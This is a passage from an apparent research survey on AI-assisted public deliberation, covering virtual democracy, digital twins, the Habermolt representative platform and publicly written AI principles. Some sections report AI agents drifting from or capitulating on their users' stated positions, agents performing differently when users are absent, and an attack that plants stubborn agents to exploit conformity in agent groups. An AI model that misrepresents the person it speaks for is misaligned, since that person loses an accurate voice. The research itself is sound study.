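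Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a prototype for dilemmas faced by driverless cars. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two unavoidable accidents. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices. The system works in four steps:

1. Describe each option by its features, such as how many people would die, their ages, and whether they were crossing legally.
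2. For each participant, find the weights on these features that best explain their choices.
3. Average the weights across all participants.
4. When a new dilemma arises, multiply each option's features by the average weights, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total.

The last step is a few multiplications, so it is fast enough for a car. The system can also handle a dilemma that no participant saw, as long as the listed features describe it. It ignores anything not on the list, however much people would have cared about it. The average participant made only about 14 choices, which is very little data for estimating one person's weights.

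Predictions will contain mistakes, and some voting rules cope with them better than others. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, proved that the Borda count is robust to random errors in predicted rankings, while a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities is not. An example shows why. Suppose 51 of 100 people rank four options A, B, C, D, and the other 49 rank them B, C, D, A. The model mistakenly swaps the first two options for about one person in ten:

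| | A against B | Borda points for A | Borda points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rankings | 51 to 49 | 153 | 249 |
| Predicted rankings | 46 to 54 | 148 | 249 |

A should win by head-to-head majorities, but the prediction errors make B win. Surveying more people wouldn't help, because every error that affects this contest goes against A. A's supporters rank B right behind A, so their preference is easy to misread, while B's supporters rank A last. The Borda count picks B with or without the errors.

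The Habermas Machine applies the Schulze rule, one of the fragile rules, to predicted rankings. Switching to Borda would give up clone-proofness. The machine's final votes use real rankings, which limits the effect of prediction errors.

### Deciding where donated food goes

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied virtual democracy outside the laboratory, working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers collect surplus food and drive it to charities and housing projects. Someone has to decide quickly where each donation goes. A nearby recipient saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people or have gone longer without a delivery.

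Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty, size and recent donations, and software learned a model of each participant's preferences from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then keep whichever of the two represented them better. They also decided how much weight each group should have, and on average gave nearly half to the staff. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, a weighted Borda count combines the rankings, and a human dispatcher sees the top of the list with an explanation.

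Applied to past donations, the system would have favoured needier recipients and spread food more evenly than the staff had, without making volunteers drive much further. Participants mostly thought the process was fair, and building the models showed staff where their decisions had been inconsistent. This is a good result for a small charity where everybody roughly agrees on the purpose, but it is much less clear whether it would hold for a question that splits a country.

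Virtual democracy is real-time in two of the three senses, since it computes instantly and its result arrives before the decision. It meets the third, reflecting the latest inputs, only if people keep updating their models. Most of its inputs are raw opinion. Visitors to the Moral Machine received no briefing and heard no opposing arguments. WeBuildAI's participants had more chance to reflect, because they saw their own models and could reject them, but they made their choices without a structured debate beforehand. Organisers could fix this by collecting the comparisons at the end of a deliberative poll. The models would then predict considered judgements, at least until those judgements faded.

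### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that uses data about a person or population to simulate what they might say or do. A twin built on a language model can process a proposal written in ordinary words, so the options no longer have to be described by a fixed list of features. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "proxy citizens" that could answer questions nobody has put to the public, forecast votes on new proposals, or fill in for people missing from a deliberation.

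Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, tested part of this idea. They asked Brazilians to choose between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, and trained language models on some of the answers. The models predicted individuals' remaining answers better than a rule that assumed everyone supports all of their own side's policies. Adding the models' predictions to a small random sample also estimated what all the participants wanted better than the sample alone did.

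Twins that start from a demographic profile do much worse than these models, which learned from real policy choices. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* gave 640 Korean profiles to GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, and compared its answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. Within demographic groups, the simulated and real answers differed by an average of 29 percentage points. On whether to promote flexible working for parents or raise the limit on parental-leave pay, every simulated person chose flexible working, compared with 61% of real people. The simulation correctly predicted which of two groups favoured a policy more in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

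The simulated people were also too alike. Two profiles of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time under the original questionnaire, while real people with matching characteristics did so 4–8% of the time. This would be a problem for any rule that protects minorities, because the simulated choices may leave out a dissenting minority within a group.

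Simulations of the American public have a similar fault. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) finds that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones but vary less within each party. Adding random noise to the answers doesn't solve this. Giving each simulated person stable differences from others in the same party helps, but the paper still concludes that a simulated public cannot replace a survey.

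### Reaching the outcome the absent person would have reached

A twin that takes part in a deliberation doesn't have to copy its person exactly. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that what matters is whether the group ends up with an equivalent result. Copying every word asks too much, since a mediator may ignore spelling and style. Judging each remark separately asks too little, because small errors can add up over several rounds. They therefore measure

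R = max L( E[Q(ω) with the real people], E[Q(ω) with the stand-ins] ),

where ω is the final outcome, Q gives its value to each participant, E is the average over many runs, and L is the size of the difference. The maximum covers all the procedures, and all the ways of valuing outcomes, that one wants the stand-ins to handle. A perfect set of stand-ins has an R of zero. If the real discussion would have led to a statement that an absent member rates 6, and the stand-in's version leads to one that the same person rates 4, the difference for that person is 2.

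Jarrett and colleagues tested this idea on data from the Habermas Machine, covering 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people. They kept the participants' written opinions and used a language model to replace only their critiques of the draft statement. When the model was trained on other people's critiques, its critiques led to revised statements with almost the same predicted approval as those based on the participants' own critiques, even when it replaced the whole group. Without that training, the model did clearly worse.

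In one discussion, a participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model generated nearly the same response, while the smaller one's output only praised the draft for capturing the nuances. The smaller model's mistake might not have mattered much, since Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tends to ignore unusual critiques. When they replaced only one person, good and bad stand-ins led to fairly similar statements.

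Testing on a single procedure can miss a stand-in that misstates someone's views, because if the procedure ignores that person, almost any stand-in will lead to the same outcome as the person would. The full criterion partly addresses this by taking the worst case over many procedures, but the experiment used only one. The approval scores also came from another model, so the people concerned never judged the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues say they intend stand-ins for testing procedures before use and do not advocate replacing human accountability in decisions.

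### Predicting a change of mind

To predict an informed public will, a twin has to change its answers when the person it represents would change their mind, as well as reproduce that person's current opinion. This is difficult partly because people's opinions don't all change in the same way. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberative polls and found that participants' positions shifted relative to one another. Support expressed during the discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified it well. A profile compiled before the discussion can't include what people will say in it.

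Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room as a test. They gave language models the profiles of the 526 participants, then asked the survey questions before and after showing them balanced briefing material. Five of the questions measured hostility towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average changes were:

| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
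| Real participants | −0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

One model predicted almost no change, one predicted a change in the wrong direction, and three predicted changes five to seven times too large. A government that relied on GPT-5.1 might conclude that public deliberation makes people hate each other more. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, but it still predicted the wrong direction of change on 12 of 47.

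Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility among the simulated participants fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among real people after a weekend of political discussion. Much of the change therefore has little to do with learning about the issues. Wali and Tayyab think the models rely on stereotypes of partisans.

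The comparison is imperfect because the real participants also met one another and questioned experts. This makes the overshooting harder to explain, since the simulated participants changed their views more despite receiving less input. Letting the models exchange views did not reliably help either, as it reduced GPT-5.1's reversals but increased Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

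*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* ran a similar test with newer models and South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents, matched to the panel by sex, age and initial opinion. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table shows the share who wanted construction to resume, among those who took a side:

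| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Lowest of six models | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Highest of six models | 89.0% | 63.3% | 49.1% |

All six models ended with a majority against the reactors, although the real panel had a clear majority in favour and each model gave the right result when asked directly. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have been off by about two points, while the best model was off by ten. The same forecast would have failed badly in Dallas.

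A convincing transcript is poor evidence that a simulation has captured deliberation. The agents gave reasons, replied to each other and often switched sides. But in a separate test on the Korean policy questions, agents who could see only their own contributions reached nearly the same positions as agents who could also see others' contributions in five of the six models. In the reactor test, an argument persuaded fewer agents when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no source, but 81–93% switched sides when the same argument appeared to be their own earlier statement.

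The agents had only five facts about each person, their debate was far less substantial than the real three-day session, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes. More detailed profiles and stronger models may give better results. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can predict considered judgements well enough to replace a deliberative poll.

Wali and Tayyab recommend first running a small deliberative poll on the topic, then simulating the same people and checking whether their simulated opinions change in the same direction and by the same amount as their real ones. They would reject a model that gets the direction wrong on questions about identity, and rescale one that predicts changes that are too large. This is sensible, though it means that a simulation can extend a real deliberation but not yet replace one. Simulation would save the most time when many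 similar questions follow from one poll.

### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Revel and Pénigaud mention proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values. They think such simulations can suggest directions, but they warn against treating the results as binding because the public will doesn't exist independently of the procedure that measures it.

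Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, worry about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones. A good model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services, or help it find the most effective way to drive them out. They propose three preconditions:

1. **Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral.** The historical data may itself reflect discrimination, so developers should also check results against what the communities report, and state which differences within a group the model can't capture.
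2. **Don't simulate people without their participation.** Those affected should help to choose the scenarios, assumptions and measures before anyone builds the model, and have a formal chance to dispute its interpretation.
3. **Don't simulate without accountability.** The public record should name whoever made each important choice, someone other than the sponsor should validate the model, and people harmed by its use should have a way to challenge it.

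The second condition is based on an argument about power. Choosing a policy involves competing values, but a simulation can make the choice look technical, and most legislators and citizens can't examine the model well enough to disagree with it. Even a result that everyone calls provisional may become the baseline for later models.

These conditions could remove most of the speed that makes simulation attractive, because co-design and independent validation could take months. A government could do this work once for a model that it uses many times, much as WeBuildAI's participants built their models before the donations arrived. The delay would be harder to justify for a single urgent question, where the practical alternative might be an official's guess.

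Luo and colleagues also argue that policy forecasts are hard to validate because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Predictions of considered judgements are easier to validate because organisers can hold a deliberative poll and compare its results with the predictions, as in the Dallas and South Korea tests. The results so far suggest caution about relying on such predictions.

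Simulations are more promising for a less demanding task. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests having agents debate to find arguments that people can then examine. The agents roughly doubled their number of distinct reasons during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. An organiser could use them to check a briefing for gaps. A bad argument would then take up a minute of a reader's time but wouldn't count as anyone's vote. The researchers had no data on real people's arguments for comparison, so they could not test whether the agents miss the same perspectives that a briefing committee would.

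Participation also requires that people know somebody is simulating them. Low and colleagues point out that simulated people usually have no way to see or correct the views attributed to them, and they built Habermolt so that each user could do both.

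## Can AI representatives deliberate while people are away?

An AI representative deliberates on behalf of one identified person, who is absent but can correct what it writes. Habermolt is the first public platform built on this idea. After one interview, a user's representative can join any number of deliberations without taking up more of the user's time.

### How Habermolt works

Low and colleagues describe the process in a May 2026 paper:

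1. The agent interviews its user in a chat and stores what it learns in a memory, a plain text that it draws on in every deliberation.
2. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those its memory seems to cover.
3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf.
4. If an important position is missing, it may also write a candidate statement meant to appeal to the whole group.
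5. It ranks all the candidate statements, and the Schulze rule picks a winner from the agents' rankings.
6. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the platform recalculates the winner.

Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation. It then interviews them on that topic before writing anything.

Deliberations have no rounds, so a new statement can arrive after most agents have ranked the old ones. Because the Schulze rule requires complete rankings, the platform places the new statement in the middle of each existing ranking until that agent considers it.

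Suppose four agents have ranked two statements. Under A, AI agents must ask the user before every payment, and under B they never have to ask. A fifth agent joins and proposes C, under which AI agents must ask only before payments above a limit the user sets.

| | Before C | When C arrives | After agent 3 considers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| Agent 2 | A, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
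| Agent 3 | A, B | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| Agent 4 | B, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Agent 5 | – | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Winner | A | A | C |

When C arrives, A still beats each rival by 3 to 2. Agent 3 then moves C to the top on its next scheduled visit, and C beats A by 3 to 2. But one of those three votes comes from agent 4, which has not considered C yet. If agent 4 later puts C last, A wins again. Starting C in the middle is fair, but the current winner can then depend on placeholders. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, so it is unclear how often agents replaced the placeholders.

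### Opinions that sound alike

By the time of the paper, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| How the opinion came about | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt agent, from memory alone | 0.745 | 766 |
| Outside agent that a user connected | 0.747 | 107 |
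| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

Habermolt's instructions for writing an opinion give the model only its own user's profile, so the agents were not copying one another. Low and colleagues suspect that the model expresses its default view of a topic instead of using what it knows about the user. Mixing models may not help, since the outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models and their opinions were just as alike. The comparison is weak because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

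Interviews have their own problem, which is that the agent's choice of questions can change a person's answer. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards a ban if their agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also chooses what to store in its memory and how to interpret a vague answer.

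### Are the winning statements any use?

Low and colleagues used ten real deliberations to compare Habermolt's winning statements with statements produced in nine other ways. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, estimated how often participants would prefer each statement to a plain AI summary. The judges also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something like a drafted law.

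| Method | Preferred to plain summary (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Habermolt's winner | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Summary, with a prompt to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representative statements tend to be less actionable. Bridging can favour vague statements in the same way. But the judges disagreed greatly about the specific summary. The Anthropic judge rated it nearly as representative as Habermolt's winner and far more actionable, so the trade-off may be mild. The users themselves never judged the statements.

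Habermolt's winning statements were vague. A score of 2 means a statement suggests a general direction without specifying who should do what. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific, but the agents would then have to rank the new version, since they endorsed a vaguer one.

### Few users correct their agents

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a Habermolt agent, only eight had ever revised one. The platform sends each user a weekly email about their agent's recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them, but this has not brought many people back. Low and Duys think people won't check their agent if nothing depends on the outcome. A deliberation with real consequences might therefore get more corrections.

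In the few corrections, users often toned down a claim, for example by describing AI as "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a second position that the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. Habermolt's own instructions may partly explain the overstatement. To prevent bland, balanced opinions, they tell the agent to open with a clear claim and forbid words like "however".

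Correcting an agent's memory affects only what it writes later. Suppose an agent has written 15 opinions, roughly the average on Habermolt, before its user notices that it exaggerates their support for open-source AI. The user would have to find and edit the old opinions one by one, and a more active agent would leave more to fix.

The platform also cannot distinguish a mistake by the agent from a change in the user's views. Low and colleagues propose asking users which it was. They would also divide the memory into separate entries and record which opinions each entry shaped, so that a correction could be applied to all of those opinions. They have not yet built either feature.

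### Taking part or being represented

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people how they felt about being represented. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, had 746 Americans divide budgets between four priorities on AI policy topics such as deepfakes and privacy. Everyone tried three processes, in random order and on different topics:

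- **Direct discussion:** the participant joined a group chat with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- **Representation:** an agent interviewed the participant, then spoke for them in a chat with other agents.
- **Single AI:** a model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget on its own.

In the two group processes, another model drafted the budget and revised it after each round of messages. At the end, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10 on average, representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

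In the "direct discussion", the participant was the only human in the chat. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer representation or a discussion with other humans, but the study did not include a discussion with other humans.

Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The calculation is

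share of gap closed = (representation − single AI) / (direct discussion − single AI).

The two figures come from questionnaires that participants answered after each process. The study's other two measures of satisfaction give lower shares:

| Measure | Representation above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
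| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Final comparison out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

(The differences are in standard deviations. The 82% comes from unrounded figures.)

In the original points, the final comparison gives 0.8 out of 1.5, or 53%. This comparison is arguably the most relevant, because people gave these ratings after trying all three processes. Representation still beat the single AI on every measure, and participants generally thought their agent had described their views accurately.

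However, the participants followed their agent's discussion and rated it as it went along, so they were not really away. One complained that the agent "was steamrolled", which someone who never looked at the transcript would not have noticed.

### What gives an agent influence?

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 deliberations in which AI-generated characters took the place of the people. Each character had an agent, and the five agents in a group ran on models from five different companies. The researchers measured influence by how close the group's final budget came to what the character wanted:

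similarity = 100 − ½ · (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|),

where p is the character's preferred percentage for each priority and g is the group's. If the character wants 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90.

Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the character's preferred percentages. Speaking later in each round also helped. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued with logic or with emotion made no significant difference.

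A second experiment used only Google's Gemini models and reported the sizes of the effects. Scaling them up to the full range of each instruction gives roughly the following:

| Advantage | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 |
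| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

For comparison, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a character's wishes when that character had an agent in the group than when it had none. If the effects add up, replacing a brief, agreeable agent with a long-winded, stubborn one would help a character about as much as having an agent at all.

People with strong, detailed views may have good reason to want an assertive agent. But users who know about these effects could exploit them, while others wouldn't think to ask for longer messages. In the study with people, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

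Low and Duys worry that users could also send several agents or push their agent to an extreme position. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses what people tell their representatives as a strategic choice. The simulations are somewhat reassuring. In the main experiment, exaggerating a preference gained less influence than stating it honestly, and in the Gemini experiment it gained no more.

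The model mattered more in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a real market in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them. The median price was $12. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, so those with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. It would be even harder to notice in a deliberation, where there are no prices to compare.

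Users who check in may also do better than those who stay away. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) found that agents in 11,200 simulated negotiations earned 13.7% more when their user was available to consult. Agents had complete information about absent users' preferences, so ignorance of those preferences does not explain the gap. A conversation at the start produced about half the gain, but users who only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing. These results may not carry over to real people looking for common ground, because the users were simulated and the agents were bargaining over a price.

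### Drift towards the model's own views

An agent that starts out faithful to its user might abandon the user's position during the discussion. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) uses the term "capitulation" for cases where an agent gives up its user's stated position under pressure, such as an ultimatum or false urgency.

Agents may also change position without any pressure. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, some groups of agents started entirely in favour of a policy, some entirely against it and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended up with similar positions. If representatives behaved like this, what their users had told them would have little effect on the outcome.

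Adding a one-line reminder of each agent's starting position sharply reduced the drift in all six models. The reminder is easy to add, but an agent that never changes its position cannot respond to a good argument.

Conformity can push a group in another direction. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed agents what the rest of their group thought and asked them to choose between two opinions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the results closely followed the formula

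chance of choosing A = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m is the share of the group that favours A minus the share that favours B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias towards A. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. If 80% of the group favours B, m is −0.6 and the chance of choosing A falls to 12%. The group then moves towards near-unanimous support for B, even though every agent has a slight bias towards A.

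An attacker could exploit this conformity by adding agents that never change their minds. In one test with 50 ordinary agents, adding 35 stubborn ones shifted the group's opinion, and the shift lasted after they left. On renewable energy, where the model's bias was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. These agents represented nobody, so the experiment does not show how well a detailed user profile would protect against conformity.

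Discussion can also lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts about an ethical dilemma or news story, then checked which important facts still appeared in the agents' messages after three rounds. GPT-4.1 lost 53% to 73% of these facts, depending on the topic and on who could talk to whom. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 38%. A fact missing from the final messages may still have played a part in the discussion, but a user who reads only those messages would miss much of what the agents started with.

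Habermolt avoids some of these problems because its agents write their opinions separately and then rank statements, instead of arguing back and forth. The model's default views can still enter through the opinions, as the similar wording suggests.

### Whose mind changes?

Even an agent that represented its user perfectly would not express a fully considered judgement. Habermolt's users answer questions about what they think but receive no balanced briefing. Their agents then read the opposing views, but most users probably never do. The result may be an accurate, up-to-date collection of raw opinions.

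In the study with people, participants' preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them, compared with 15.4 after they took part in the discussion themselves. This gives some reason to hope that following an agent's discussion may change people's minds nearly as much as joining in. However, the study had no control group, so some of the shift may have come from people dividing up 100 points a little differently the second time.

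The agent also needs a rule for handling arguments that might persuade its user. Anthis and colleagues allowed agents to adjust the position they argued for, but not to claim that the user had changed their mind or to accept a proposal on the user's behalf. These limits keep the record accurate, but the adjusted position can still influence the final budget before the user has had a chance to disagree.

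### Which remedies have been tested?

Researchers have suggested several remedies, but have tested few of them:

| Remedy | Problem | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking budgets | Unequal influence | None |
| Reminding the agent of its user's position | Drift | Works in simulations |
| A new interview for each topic | Similar opinions | Less similarity in 33 opinions |
| Weekly review emails | Uncorrected mistakes | In use, but few users revise |
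| Memory entries linked to past opinions | Mistakes in old deliberations | None |
| The user's approval before submission | Misrepresentation | In use for policy proposals |

A speaking budget might let each agent send up to ten messages whenever it chose. In the simulations by Anthis and colleagues, agents with longer messages had more influence even though every agent had one message per round. A useful budget would therefore have to limit words as well as messages. It might also need to control the order of messages, or agents could save theirs for the end.

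Giving everyone the same model, as Anthis and colleagues did in their study with people, would remove one source of inequality. But any bias in that model would affect every user's representative.

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, uses a chatbot to turn citizens' problems into policy proposals. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), the party accepts the chatbot's summary only after the citizen confirms that it matches their experience.

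Under the same rule on Habermolt, an absent user's opinion would have to wait for their approval, so the result would no longer update without them. But approving the average agent's 15 opinions would take only 15 minutes, at a minute each. The platform could show the strongest opposing argument next to each draft, giving users a chance to change their minds before their agent speaks for them.

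## Can the public set principles in advance for AI to apply?

AI representatives still have to deliberate on each question as it comes up, so standing principles could save more time. The public would deliberate slowly on a few aims or rules, and an AI system would then apply them to thousands of cases within seconds. But the system would have to apply them as the public meant them, including in cases nobody had discussed.

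### Separating aims from predictions

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya et al., 2024) starts from the problem that when people are asked how an AI system should behave, their answers mix what they want with what they expect to happen. In the paper's example, Alice compares chatbot responses to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive but has no medical training, so she may prefer a response that makes survival less likely.

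Mixing the two can also hide agreement. In simplified form, Konya and colleagues model a person's support for an action as

support = Σ (how much the person wants aim j) × (how much they expect the action to raise the chance of j).

Suppose Ann and Ben both want to prevent mistaken payments by AI agents, and both give this aim a value of 1. Ann expects that a rule requiring agents to ask before every payment would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Ben expects people to click "yes" without reading, which would lower it by 5 points. Ann's support for the rule is therefore 0.20 and Ben's is −0.05, so they vote on opposite sides despite having the same aim. If good evidence indicates that the rule would raise the chance by 10 points, it serves Ben's aim as well as Ann's.

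Konya and colleagues therefore ask the public to vote only on objectives, which are outcomes to achieve or avoid and values to respect along the way. Experts then write the rules of behaviour that they predict will achieve those objectives. The researchers tried this on three kinds of mental health conversation: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 600 members of the US public and seven mental health experts produced the objectives in four steps:

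1. **Generate.** About 300 people learned about the topic on Remesh, considered the trade-offs and proposed outcomes and values. GPT-4 turned the proposals with the broadest support across groups into draft objectives.
2. **Refine.** The experts revised the drafts in a workshop.
3. **Vote.** Another 300 or so people voted on each objective and ranked them.
4. **Ratify.** The researchers kept the objectives that passed the thresholds for overall and bridging support.

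Between 96% and 98% of voters supported each final set, and support was at least 92% in every demographic group. An earlier policy on AI behaviour, which came from a similar process but specified the behaviour itself, had 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating objectives from predictions explains the difference. That is plausible, but the objectives may also be popular because they don't mention downsides. For example, hardly anyone would oppose the objective that a user in a high-risk situation avoids impulsive actions.

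The participants were also unusually keen on AI. Only 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center.

### Turning objectives into a score

With help from GPT-4, the experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. For example, to stop users from forming a false picture of mental health, a chatbot should never promise that a recommendation will improve their symptoms. Several experts then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

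When a chatbot responds to a user, another model grades the response on each relevant rule, from 1 for following it to −1 for breaking it. The overall score is

score = Σ (weight × grade) / Σ weight.

Suppose two rules apply, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25, and the response follows the first but breaks the second. The score is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1)) / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.33.

A developer could use such scores to train a model, test it before release, or block any response that scores below a threshold while the model is in use.

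To test the scores, mental health experts rated how well 65 responses served the objectives. The correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.841. If the experts considered one response good and another bad, the good one would score higher about 96% of the time. This is a strong result for a simple formula, though 65 responses is a small sample. The weights hardly mattered, since the correlation was still 0.833 when every rule counted equally.

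Experts provided both the rules and the ratings, so the test shows that software can reproduce expert judgement. Nobody tracked what happened to users, so the test is not evidence that they would be better off.

The experts' reactions give some further support for separating aims from predictions. Before considering the objectives, the experts said whether they personally supported each rule. Their answers had a weak negative correlation (−0.17) with how useful the rule was for scoring responses, while their later judgements of how the rule would affect the objectives had a weak positive correlation (0.23) with its usefulness. If this holds up in a larger sample, even a specialist's first reaction to a rule is a poor guide to its value.

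The formula has two weaknesses that would matter more in real use. A response that follows nine of ten equally weighted rules and breaks the other scores 0.8, even if the broken rule is the one that prevents a suicide. Some rules should probably work as vetoes instead. The formula also weights all the objectives equally, so the public's ranking of them has no effect on the score when they conflict.

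### A constitution from the public

In the earlier *Collective Constitutional AI* experiment, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles on Polis and vote on one another's proposals. No experts translated the principles into rules. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution.

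After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers ranked them by group-informed consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. They then reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is slightly unfair. The lowest score that made the list was 0.723, which required support from an estimated 72% or more of each of the two groups Polis had found. A minority that the software had missed could still have lost every vote.

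Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The difference was particularly large for disability, which the public's principles mentioned explicitly. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

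On political questions, the public's model reflected Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, since the public had asked for impartiality. Many people apparently want a chatbot that doesn't take sides, even their own, which is a good reason to ask people about principles as well as opinions.

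The principles were mostly raw opinion, since participants received no briefing on the arguments and could not discuss the statements. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question was still open.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that many statements in the public's constitution are too vague to guide a model. One principle tells it to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Their alternative, the moral graph, records which values people consider wise in a particular situation. They tested it on 500 Americans, using three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The process took a median of 15 minutes:

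1. A chatbot asks the participant what the response should take into account. If they answer with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to.
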